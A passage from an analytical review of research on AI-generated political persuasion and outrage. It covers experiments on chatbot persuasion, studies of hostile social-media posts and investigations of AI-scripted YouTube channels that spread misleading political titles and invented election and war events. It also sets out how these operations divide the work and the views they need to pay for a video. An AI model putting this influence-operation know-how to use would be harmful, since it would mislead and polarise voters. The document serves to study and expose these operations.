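A separate study in *Nature*, on chatbots that argued for election candidates, does seem to have examined anger. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute (Bailey and Torres, 2025), reports that the chatbots were most persuasive when they were calm, used evidence and acknowledged people's concerns, and that stimulating anger was among the less effective strategies. Unless the researchers assigned that strategy at random, however, the chatbots may have used it mostly with people who were already resisting.

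### Calm and partisan messages

Most outrage reaches people as a post, an article or a script rather than as a conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also had some participants read a single 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations with these models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, which implies that the messages had an effect of about 7 points. Smaller studies have not found this advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments, with about 1,800 people each, in which interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

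Older models also wrote persuasive messages, which readers thought sounded calm. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments from late 2022, in which 4,829 Americans read messages on policies such as a smoking ban, an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. Messages by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 raised support by about 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Two of the experiments also tested messages by ordinary people, which raised support by about as much. Around 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it, so the results apply to text without an AI label.

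Readers rated the AI authors as less angry, more logical and better informed than the human authors. Bai and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. It suggested that seeming less angry gave the AI messages an advantage of 0.28 points over the human ones, compared with 0.40 points for seeming to use more facts and evidence. The human messages made up for this by seeming more original. The researchers warn that mediation analysis is a weak way to identify causes. Readers who were persuaded by a message may have been more willing to see its author as calm and sensible.

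Hostility towards political opponents might persuade people even if emotion in general doesn't, since references to opponents strongly predict sharing. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing this. GPT-4 wrote messages for and against three statements, about rigged elections, deportations and vaccine mandates. Some messages were plain, and others imitated the language and beliefs of a committed Democrat or Republican. The sample was 4,955 Americans, about half from each party.

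Overall, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than plain messages or messages in the other party's voice. Some issues were exceptions. When the message claimed that US elections are rigged, the voice of the reader's own party was 4.3 points more persuasive than the other party's. Its 2.6-point advantage over a plain message was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

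The researchers told GPT-4 not to use party labels or refer openly to liberals or conservatives, so the messages could hardly attack the other side, which is the most hostile part of partisan writing. Readers correctly guessed the party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time. Imitating a party's style seems to make a message little more persuasive, but a post that says the other party is stealing the election might do more.

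GPT-4's plain messages matched those of eight professional political consultants, and beat them only when arguing for right-leaning positions. However, all eight consultants were Democrats.

### Information does not always help

Whether facts persuade better than emotion is less settled than the British experiments suggest. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants that used the same information instruction. Seven models argued about raising the US minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants, and they almost never refused. The table shows how many percentage points each model shifted support towards its side, compared with a control group.

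| Experiment and model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| August 2025, Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| August 2025, GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| November 2025, Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
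| November 2025, Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| November 2025, GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |

Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok but hurts GPT. The evidence for harm is stronger. In the August experiment, a difference of up to about three points could easily be chance, so only GPT-4.1's drop stands out. The November estimates are less precise, but GPT-5's large drop also suggests harm.

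This is hard to reconcile with the British experiments, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 benefited most from the same instruction. Newer GPT models may already argue well without the instruction. The American experiments also covered only two issues, compared with 707 in Britain, and people may already have heard most of the relevant facts about the minimum wage.

The researchers looked for reasons why some models did better by examining 4,790 conversations. GPT-5 mini compared samples of them and proposed strategies as possible explanations, and the researchers reduced these to ten. GPT-5.2 then scored every conversation from 1 to 5 on each strategy. The table shows how much more people's opinions moved towards the chatbot's side, on a five-point scale, for each extra point a conversation scored on a strategy.

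| Strategy | Association with opinion change |
|---|---|
| Suggesting actions outside the chat | +0.379 |
| Citing sources, evidence and numbers | +0.007, not significant |
| Hedging and admitting trade-offs | −0.117 |
| Challenging or rebutting the participant | −0.334 |

Confrontation was therefore associated with less persuasion. The researchers did not assign the strategies, so these results are only correlations and give limited reason to doubt that aggressive text changes minds. A participant who keeps objecting gives a chatbot more to rebut, and would probably have been hard to persuade anyway. A chatbot may also be more likely to suggest signing a petition to a participant who is already coming round. Either would produce the pattern in the table even if the strategies had no effect.

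The measure also differs from outrage because it records arguments with the person in the conversation, while an angry post usually invites readers to join the writer against somebody else. Someone who would resent being told they are wrong about the minimum wage may enjoy reading that greedy employers are to blame for low pay. Appeals to morals and values were among the seven strategies associated with more persuasion, but this is also a correlation.

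### Converting opponents and mobilising supporters

A political message can succeed by changing the minds of opponents or undecided people, or by mobilising supporters to vote, donate or sign something. A message that mobilises supporters may not change anyone's opinion, so researchers who measure only opinions would count it as a failure.

Conversations with AI can persuade people to support positions they initially opposed. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of initial opponents supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people. In the November experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view and shifted support by 12 to 19 points, depending on the model. Bai and colleagues found that the older written messages had a larger effect on people who were already more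 supportive, so those messages may have strengthened existing views more than they converted opponents.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The control group talked to an AI about something unrelated, so part of the effect may come simply from spending a few minutes on the petition.

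The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but they increased signing mostly among people who did. The researchers checked that this was not just because supporters' opinions had little room to rise. They did not plan the analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated, but it fits the distinction between conversion and mobilisation well.

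The best strategy also depended on the goal. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, giving people information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing (r = 0.18), but with only eight strategies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The poor result for information is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things.

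One of the eight strategies, emotional activation, used empathy and moral outrage. It increased signing, but by less than planning did. Emotion can therefore help mobilise people, but this experiment gives no evidence that it is especially effective. Because the strategy combined outrage with empathy, the results don't show how well outrage would work alone.

#### Could outrage work without changing minds?

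These findings may explain why emotion is popular with campaigners despite its weak effects in experiments. Outrage may hold people's attention and get supporters to act while doing little to convert opponents. Bailey and Torres point out that campaign emails and advertisements traditionally use emotion to prompt donations, signatures and votes rather than to win arguments.

Suppose 1,000 supporters read a calm appeal and 50 donate, while another 1,000 read an angry one and 80 donate. If neither appeal changes anyone's opinion, an opinion survey would show no difference between the two groups, even though the angry appeal brought in 60% more donors.

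Attention could matter even when the goal is to change minds. Suppose a calm post moves its readers by 3 points and an angry one moves them by 2. The calm post would have the larger effect in an experiment where equal numbers read each. Outside the experiment, the angry post would have the larger total effect if it attracted more than one and a half times as many readers. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to mobilising people with AI may be getting them to engage at all, and that is where outrage is most likely to help.

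Few of these experiments could detect such an advantage. The table shows what each one varied and measured.

| Study | Emotional element that researchers varied | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Climate article study | Hope, threat, sadness or anger | Persuasion |
| Chen and Eger | Amount of emotion of any kind | Convincingness |
| Chen, Greschner and colleagues | Six emotions, often not the intended one | Fallacy detection, convincingness |
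| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Storytelling and moral reframing, but not anger | Opinions |
| Bai and colleagues | None | Opinions |
| Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues | Partisan language without party labels | Opinions |
| Chen, Kalla and Le | None | Opinions |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | None | Opinions, donations |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues | Empathy and moral outrage together | Opinions, petition signing, donations |

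Only the petition experiments both varied something close to outrage and measured real political action. But the researchers paid people to take part, so the results can't show whether an angry message would have attracted more people. The other experiments have the same limitation. Most participants in the British conversations stayed longer than the required two turns, but they had already agreed to take part in a study, whereas people on a social media feed can scroll past a message.

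Most of the experiments also measured opinions immediately afterwards. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted some participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, but they did not compare angry conversations with calm ones. Anger might fade faster than a change of mind based on facts, or people might remember a scandal after forgetting the statistics. A scale that measures only agreement with a policy would also miss any growing dislike of its supporters.

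Campaigns are well placed to run a better test. They could send angry and calm versions of the same appeal to random halves of a mailing list, let people ignore them, and count how many open the message and donate. But mailing lists consist mostly of supporters, so testing whether the appeals change opponents' minds would mean sending them to opponents too and asking for their opinions some weeks later.

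## Experiments on anger and hostility in readers

A political message can make readers angry, or colder towards people who disagree with them, without changing their policy views. Researchers have tested this by provoking anger in surveys and by changing how many hostile posts people see on social media. They have done much less research on text written by AI.

Neuroscience News' *Angry Politicians Make Angry Voters* describes an online experiment by Carey Stapleton and Ryan Dawkins. Participants saw either an angry or an unemotional debate between a Democrat and a Republican running for Congress. Those who saw an angry politician from their own party expressed more anger, disgust and outrage.

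### What anger does to judgement

Anger seems to move political views more than fear does. *Emotions and Policy Views* (Algan, Davoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a late-2024 US survey experiment on climate change. Some participants watched a video of people trapped in California wildfires. Others watched a version that also blamed the power company PG&E for failing to replace ageing equipment, and the government for favouring corporations. The first video mainly raised fear and the second anger, though each raised some of both.

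The anger video affected all four outcomes, while the fear video had no significant effect on any of them. The table shows the anger video's effects as a share of the gap between Kamala Harris voters and Donald Trump voters.

| Outcome | Effect of the anger video |
|---|---|
| General attitudes to climate change | 22% |
| Support for climate policies | 12% |
| Support for redistributive climate policies | 16% |
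| Willingness to change one's own behaviour | 24% |

The two videos also contained different information, so some participants may have responded to the facts about PG&E rather than to their own anger. That would explain the increased support for regulation. It is less convincing for the increased willingness to eat less meat, since a badly maintained power line has nothing to do with meat. The paper is an incomplete draft that gives two different sample sizes for this experiment (6,366 and 5,390), so the exact percentages may change.

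In a separate experiment just before the election, Algan and colleagues used upsetting videos and questions to provoke negative emotions, mostly anger and outrage. This increased participants' support for trade protection and immigration restrictions, which Trump favoured, but also for redistribution, which Harris voters favour more. Participants did not become more populist or less attached to democracy.

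The researchers present these as general effects of emotion because the wildfire videos had nothing to do with trade or immigration. But the questions directed participants' anger at new targets. Before answering questions about trade policy, participants had to write about what made them "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries such as China.

This may explain an apparent conflict with experiments by Fade Eadeh and Alan Lambert. WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025) reports that across three experiments with over 2,000 people, anger about terrorism was associated with more support for aggressive military policies but did not affect views on abortion or big business. In Eadeh's earlier work, anger about threats to health care or the environment moved people towards liberal positions on those issues. Anger appears to make people harsher towards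 whatever they are angry about, so someone who wants to use it has to direct it at a particular target.

Anger may also change which leaders people want. *Experimentally-induced anger sways political preferences toward dominant-looking leaders, study finds* (Ellwood, 2022) describes two experiments in which 194 and 647 participants chose between pairs of computer-generated faces in an imaginary election. The researchers then made them angry by giving them anagrams, more than half of them unsolvable, and telling them they had scored below average. Angrier participants were more likely to switch to faces that looked dominant and untrustworthy, while anxiety made no difference.

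*Prescribing political emotions*, a preregistered experiment with 1,000 US citizens, tested whether people adopt the emotion they think their party feels. Participants picked a political issue and said whether it made them fearful or angry. The researchers told some that most of their party felt the other emotion, and these participants moved towards it more than a control group did. Moving from fear to anger increased participants' preference for authoritarian-looking leaders. People who were stressed or had difficulty identifying their feelings were easier to shift.

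A network of fake accounts could use the same mechanism, because hundreds of furious posts written as if by one party's supporters can make the whole party seem furious. Choosing a face is very different from voting in an election, though, where voters know the candidates' names, parties and records.

*From outrage to action* reviews research that links anger to partisan animosity and more punitive judgements, but also to greater interest in politics and higher turnout.

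### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

The strongest evidence on readers comes from a ten-day field experiment on X in the summer of 2024. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans, who installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. The extension left the feeds unchanged for the first three days.

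A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four of these signs counted as hostile. For one group, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. For another, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

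Participants answered short questions in the feed and a longer survey the day after the experiment. The table gives all effects as differences from the control groups, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
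| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The results are unusually convincing because participants used their own feeds, the effects went in opposite directions in the two groups, and about three quarters of participants noticed no change to their experience of X. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals for warmth after the experiment run from 0.15 to 4.06 in one group and from −4.79 to −0.17 in the other, so both true effects could be close to zero.

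These effects came from modest exposure. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. One group saw about 91% fewer hostile posts than its controls (about 15 fewer a day), while the other saw 23% more (about four more a day). Adding about four hostile posts a day seems to have cooled feelings about as much as removing about 15 warmed them. That could be chance, given the wide intervals, but the added posts may also have been more effective because they took the participant's side against the other party.

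The final survey found no significant effect on emotions. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the anger was short-lived. The survey could also have missed a small difference because it used a cruder measure. Participants recalled how often they had felt each emotion on social media that week and rated it on a five-point scale.

Neither treatment significantly changed how much people liked, shared or posted, or how long they spent on X. Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that references to opponents strongly predict sharing. The two measures differ, since a post can mock the other party without showing four of the eight signs.

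### Posts that an algorithm picks for engagement

If a platform's own ranking favours hostile posts, nobody has to add them to a feed. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm ranked highest and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all the tweets in random order.

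The tweets the algorithm chose made readers angrier than the most recent tweets did, by 0.27 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.37 for political ones. They also made readers happier, sadder and more anxious, but these effects were less than half as large. Readers felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents and 0.08 better about their own side after reading the algorithm's tweets.

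People said the political tweets that the algorithm chose were less valuable to them than the most recent political tweets. When the researchers simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted to see, it contained less anger and hostility. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

These effects may not last. Participants rated their feelings after every tweet, which captures a momentary reaction and may encourage people to report one. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 study by Guess and colleagues, who changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram and measured general attitudes between two weeks and three months later. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

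### How much a few points matter

Piccardi and colleagues equate their effects with three to four years of rising hostility between Americans, but the comparison depends on which trend researchers use. Piccardi's team treats 2.11 points as three years, or 0.7 points a year. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, treat 4.3 points as eight years, or about 0.54 points a year. At that rate, 2.11 points would equal nearly four years. Both teams also compare a change that may vanish within days with one that has lasted for decades.

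Comparing the effect with differences between individuals gives a better sense of its size. In one of the experiments by Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats' ratings of Republicans had a standard deviation of about 20 points. If ratings on X had a similar spread and were normally distributed, a 2.11-point effect would be about 0.1 standard deviations. A random person from the group with fewer hostile posts would then feel warmer towards the other party than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A difference this small would be hard to notice in one reader, though it could matter across millions.

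Changing how people feel about political opponents does not necessarily change their other attitudes or their behaviour. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes a brewery advert, just over four minutes long, in which political opponents build furniture together and then talk over a beer. In an earlier experiment, the advert reduced partisan animosity by 0.53 standard deviations, about five times the feed effect, but barely changed antidemocratic attitudes. In *Reducing affective polarization does not affect false news sharing or truth discernment*, Anderson, Byles and colleagues (2026) also improved people's feelings about opponents but found no measurable effect on their willingness to share false news.

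### Chatbots and stories that reduce hostility

Experiments that measure how hostile AI-written partisan text affects readers' anger or their feelings about the other party are hard to find. Most of the relevant studies have tested whether AI can make people less hostile.

Lira Luttges and colleagues had chatbots play typical members of the other party. In one study, 500 Democrats and Republicans talked to such a bot about environmental policy for ten minutes, and their warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points. In another, 679 Democrats talked to a Republican bot, argued with a bot about cats and dogs, or played Space Invaders. Those who talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29.2 points on average, compared with about 17 in the other two groups.

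The bots may have worked by correcting false beliefs. Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans care about buying environmentally friendly products. The Republican bot also scored lower on this than real Republicans (3.08 compared with 3.73 on a five-point scale), but its score was closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses. A caricature can therefore reduce hostility if readers expected something worse. By the same logic, a bot more extreme than people expected might increase it.

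Part of the effect could be that participants rated the polite bot they had just met instead of Republicans in general. A further study of behaviour provides some evidence against this. Its 1,069 participants had to choose between talking to a real member of the other party and spending three minutes thinking about their own death. Among those who had talked with an opposing bot, 67% chose to talk to the person, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs.

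In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied both the chatbot's party and whether it agreed with the participant. Each of the 1,983 participants discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot in up to four exchanges. The table compares three types of chatbot with one from the participant's party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Change in affective polarisation | Main reason |
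|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | Warmer towards the other party (+4.27) |
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | Colder towards own party (−2.28) |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | Warmer towards the other party (+2.28) |

The own-party bot that disagreed reduced polarisation mainly by making people like their own side less, without making them like their opponents much more. The effect of the opposing bot that disagreed is doubtful, because it disappeared among participants who had correctly identified the bot's position.

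Kim and colleagues chose the agreeing own-party bot as the baseline because talking with it resembles most people's everyday political conversations. The bot also resembles a partisan AI account talking to its followers. Comparisons with this baseline cannot separate how much the other bots reduced polarisation from how much the agreeing bot increased it.

A combative AI is not always worse than a collaborative one. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 Americans argue with either a collaborative or an adversarial chatbot, while another 58 wrote an essay alone. When people defended their own views, the gap between their opinions of people who agreed with them and people who disagreed shrank by 0.27 standard deviations after a collaborative discussion and 0.34 after an adversarial debate.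 When they were told to argue against their own views, the collaborative chatbot narrowed the gap more.

Across all conditions, however, the chatbots did not clearly outperform the essays. People who defended their views against a chatbot also ended up less supportive of democratic norms than those who defended them in an essay, although the essay group was very small. Even a chatbot that argues against the user is far more civil than a rage-bait account.

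The closest test of emotional wording used friendly rather than angry text. In *Can Generative AI Promote Democracy?*, 321 college students listened to five AI-generated civic stories and afterwards had more favourable attitudes towards political opponents. Adding descriptive and emotive language made no further difference. Angry language might still have an effect, because it gives readers somebody to blame. Wang and colleagues found slightly lower hostility on Reddit after ChatGPT's release, but they measured the wording of comments rather than its effect on readers.

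### Applying the results to AI text

Most causal evidence that hostile posts make readers hostile therefore concerns posts written by people. Carrying it over to AI text requires four assumptions:

1. Hostile posts by people make readers angrier and colder towards the other party.
2. Language models can write posts that are hostile in the same ways.
3. Readers react to these posts as they would to a person's.
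4. AI posts add to the hostility people see instead of replacing hostile posts by people.

The experiment on X supports the assumption about human posts, at least over a week. Models can write hostile text when someone asks for it or selects for it, although they often miss the specific emotion requested. Whether AI posts add to the hostility people see depends on how many readers they reach, because a feed has limited room and an AI post may replace an equally angry human one.

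The weakest assumption is that readers react in the same way. The evidence for it comes from research on persuasion. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were. But this is poor evidence that readers get equally angry, since the AI messages that Bai and colleagues tested persuaded about as well as ordinary people's but sounded less angry.

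Generated text may also lack some features of real posts, such as a familiar author, details of that day's events and thousands of visible likes. But an operator can discard every draft that isn't angry enough, which few human writers bother to do. Researchers could test which matters more by using Piccardi and colleagues' method to add matched human and AI posts to people's feeds.

### Repeated exposure

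Someone who follows a partisan channel may see its posts every day for years, while most experiments last one session. The effects of single sessions tend to fade quickly. When Lira Luttges and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute conversation raised warmth by 9.75 points. A week later, the estimated effect was 1.03 points and no longer statistically significant, although other analyses of the data suggested that a small effect remained. Kim and colleagues found no effect on warmth or affective polarisation after a month.

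Repeated reading could still have a large effect, depending on how fast each day's effect fades. Suppose each day of reading cools someone's feelings by *d* points and a fraction *r* of the accumulated effect survives until the next day. After *n* days the total is *d*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), which levels off at *d*/(1 − *r*).

If hostility fades as fast as warmth did in the chatbot follow-up, *r* is about 0.73. One week of reading would then produce 89% of the maximum effect, and the 2.48-point cooling on X would level off at about 2.8 points. If *r* is 0.95, the cooling would eventually reach about 8.2 points. Nobody seems to have measured how fast the effect of hostile posts fades, so either value is possible. The Facebook and Instagram results give some reason to expect little accumulation, but that study changed how the platforms ranked posts in general, not specifically how much hostility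 people saw.

The model also assumes that every day has the same effect. Readers might get used to outrage and react less, or tire of it and leave the platform. They might also become quicker to see malice in anything an opponent does. Zhu and colleagues brought participants back for a second session after 14 days, and found that those who defended their own views improved slightly at taking other people's perspectives in the first session but did not improve further in the second. This hints at diminishing effects, though the conversations were civil.

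Long-term exposure may also change what people write. Users who get likes for outrage post more of it, and Milli and colleagues point out that ranking by engagement can alter the supply of posts in this way. Experiments that change the feeds of a few hundred scattered volunteers cannot detect this, because everyone else on the platform keeps posting as before.

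## Investigations of working operations

Experiments can measure how a hostile post affects its readers, but they can't show who uses AI to write such posts or how many people see them. Journalists, researchers and AI companies have tried to find out by investigating operations that were already running. Some of these operations were businesses that seem to have made their money from advertising, while others worked for governments, political movements or paying clients.

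### The ghost creators

*AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) described a wave of AI-generated channels that told stories of economic collapse in states run by Democrats. One channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. Two researchers at Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, had been following such channels when they noticed about a dozen that seemed to use similar scripts but had real people on screen. They and Tani set out to find out who was behind them.

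Each video showed one person talking to the camera about the news. The presenters went by names such as William, Omar and Victoria Foster, and mostly stayed in character for months. A typical title combined a Democratic politician's name, a verb in capitals, and either a scandal or bad economic news.

The titles were often wrong. One said that New York governor Kathy Hochul had refused to approve a tax proposed by Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, when she had backed it. Another said Mamdani was panicking as Hilton shut down hotels, but the video never claimed he was and argued the opposite.

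The scripts were more accurate than the videos' titles. According to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*, Riddance analysed 622 transcripts and found that most of the underlying claims followed real news reports. The main themes were high taxes, budget problems and companies leaving Democratic states. People who scroll past a video see only its title, so the titles, which were the most misleading part, probably reached many more people than the view counts suggest.

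The politicians in these titles panic, cry and freak out, which invites viewers to enjoy an opponent's distress as much as to be angry about a wrong, so it isn't obvious that the titles worked through outrage.

The evidence that language models wrote the scripts is good but indirect. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and two channels had 304 script segments in common. This repetition shows that the scripts had a common source, but that source could be a human writer with a template. An AI detector rated the written descriptions of one channel's videos as entirely AI-generated, but this is weaker evidence that AI wrote the spoken scripts.

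Tani traced the network to Caleb Chan, whose companies Virelox and Casgains had advertised for presenters. One advertisement offered $26 a video. The actor who played William said he was a paid spokesperson, did not know who was paying him, and had got the work through a broker, Casgains. The actor who played Omar said the channels were his own and expressed his political views, which he described as libertarian socialist. Chan had posted that he created an average of two channels a day using "AI + systems, heavy emphasis on the AI part".

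A presenter called Felmon worked for both political sides. He first appeared on a channel that attacked Donald Trump in videos with titles about him collapsing and showing signs of dementia. That channel stopped posting in May 2026, after fewer of its videos had become popular. Within weeks he was making daily videos about the failings of Democrats for New York Reports, a pro-Trump channel.

Chan denied working for campaigns, political organisations or paying clients, and said that a team of more than 50 people managed the videos. He also denied using synthetic presenters or spam bots, but did not deny using AI to write scripts. He said that Virelox had no connection with New York Reports. If that is true, Felmon may simply have been an actor who changed employers, and his switch would be weak evidence that one operator was producing content for both sides.

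Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026) reports that YouTube then removed 20 channels for breaking its spam rules. The investigation had named 13 of them, and the other seven were related to those. Chan confirmed the details of the reporting but presented himself as politically committed and said he had exposed "hypocritical socialists", so his motive is less certain than it first appeared. His background in growth marketing suggests he wanted money, but videos attacking Democrats would have served either a financial or a political aim.

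### Other video networks

Earlier operations had also hired presenters. Global News' *‘Spam’ videos use actors to spread fake Canadian political, western separatism content* describes three Canadian-themed operations in 2025 whose hosts advertised themselves elsewhere as voice-over artists or presenters. Two of the operations ran both left-leaning and right-leaning stories. The scripts showed signs of AI help, including repetitive wording and basic errors. One referred to Justin Trudeau's government five months after he had resigned as prime minister. The owner of one channel denied using AI.

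In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, an investigation found voice actors on YouTube reading scripts taken from fringe political websites. Those operators had to copy other people's writing, whereas a language model can write a new script on any story, with any slant.

Three larger studies cover networks that relied more heavily on automation. The non-profit group Reset Tech studied the British channels hostile to Labour. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* covers channels that posed as Canadian news outlets around the 2025 federal election. DFRLab also studied war coverage in English and Russian.

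| Network | Channels | Views | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost creators | About a dozen | 45 million | Spring to August 2026 |
| British channels | Over 150 | 1.2 billion | 2025 |
| Canadian channels | 42 | Over 5 million | Until YouTube removed most of them in 2025 |
| War coverage | 26 | Over 1.8 billion | Since each channel opened |

The view count for war coverage is the least informative. One channel accounts for more than a billion of the views, and some channels opened long before 2025, the oldest in 2007. DFRLab suspects somebody turned these older channels into content farms in 2025, so an unknown share of the views may come from earlier videos that had nothing to do with AI.

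In Canada, DFRLab analysed 771 videos and found that the election recounts were the most common subject. Twenty-three videos cast doubt on the electoral process. Seventeen raised suspicions about Vancouver South, claiming that ballots were missing or outnumbered the registered voters. No district of that name took part in the election, because officials had renamed it, and DFRLab found no credible reports of trouble in its replacement. DFRLab suggests that the language model may have made the incident up. If so, the videos gave viewers a wrong to be angry about and somebody to blame, even though nobody had decided to invent either.

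The Canadian scripts were also less favourable to Mark Carney, the Liberal prime minister, than to two conservative politicians. DFRLab measured this by comparing sentences about each politician with sample positive and negative sentences, and calls the result approximate. Three channels posted videos about Carney in tears with the same title and almost the same script, and the most popular version got 220,000 views.

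The war channels were calmer. They mixed real news with invented events, such as strikes on the Polish city of Rzeszów, and a synthetic voice read both in the same neutral tone. The emotion was in the titles and thumbnails. A false report of an attack on Poland may also frighten people more than it angers them, so a large audience for these videos does not necessarily mean a large audience for outrage.

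Other researchers have found similar networks. New Geopolitics' *The Infinite Slop Machine* (2026) documents more than 29 YouTube accounts that published AI-generated videos about geopolitics between March and December 2025. Sadek and Turner's *Pundit by Prompt* describes over 300 accounts and other outlets featuring AI-generated experts or deepfakes of public figures, mostly in English and Spanish. New Geopolitics calls the network it documents an influence operation, while DFRLab describes the war channels as farming views, though the two kinds of operation can look the same from outside.

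### How the work is divided

Several people or programs can share the work of making these videos. Somebody picks a story that is already attracting attention. A language model writes some or all of the script, and an actor or a synthetic voice reads it. The operator publishes the result, often on several channels, then checks the statistics and chooses the next story.

The ghost creators' operator had a dashboard for that last job. It tracked the channels' videos, labelled the channels "anti-Dem" and showed who was watching. Victoria Foster's audience was 85% American, 80% male and 80% over 55. Tani points out that ordinary media companies study their audiences in much the same way.

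Choosing stories by their statistics is the same selection by audience response that researchers have tested with simulated voters, except that a person makes the choice, one video at a time. Felmon's anti-Trump channel closed when its videos stopped becoming popular, which fits this pattern.

The war coverage provides weaker evidence of the same thing. Several channels concentrated on Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer and autumn of 2025, then switched to Ukraine together, and some later moved to Iran. DFRLab thinks the operators may have been testing which conflicts drew the most engagement, but they may also have been following the news.

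### What a video costs and earns

The price of a presenter gives a rough idea of how few viewers such a business needs. Suppose a channel receives $3 in advertising revenue for every thousand views. This rate is an assumption, as nobody has published the network's earnings, and real rates vary with the country, the subject and the time of year. The number of views that pays for a video is

views needed = 1,000 × cost of the video / revenue per thousand views

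A $26 presenter fee therefore takes about 8,700 views to recover. The video in which William reported on a celebrity exodus from New York got 474,000 views, which would bring in about $1,420, enough to pay presenters for 54 videos. An operator can cover its presenter fees even if most of its videos fail, as long as one occasionally does this well.

Besides paying the presenter's fee, someone has to edit the videos, manage the actors, pay for software and replace any channels that YouTube removes. The table compares the fee alone with a hypothetical total cost of $100 a video.

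| Cost of one video | Views needed at $1 per thousand | At $3 | At $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26 | 26,000 | 8,667 | 2,600 |
| $100 | 100,000 | 33,333 | 10,000 |

At $3 per thousand, the ghost creators' 45 million views would have earned about $135,000 over several months. That fits the lower end of Tani's estimate that a small media organisation with such an audience can make tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. If the 622 transcripts cover most of the network's videos, paying the presenters cost about $16,000 in total.

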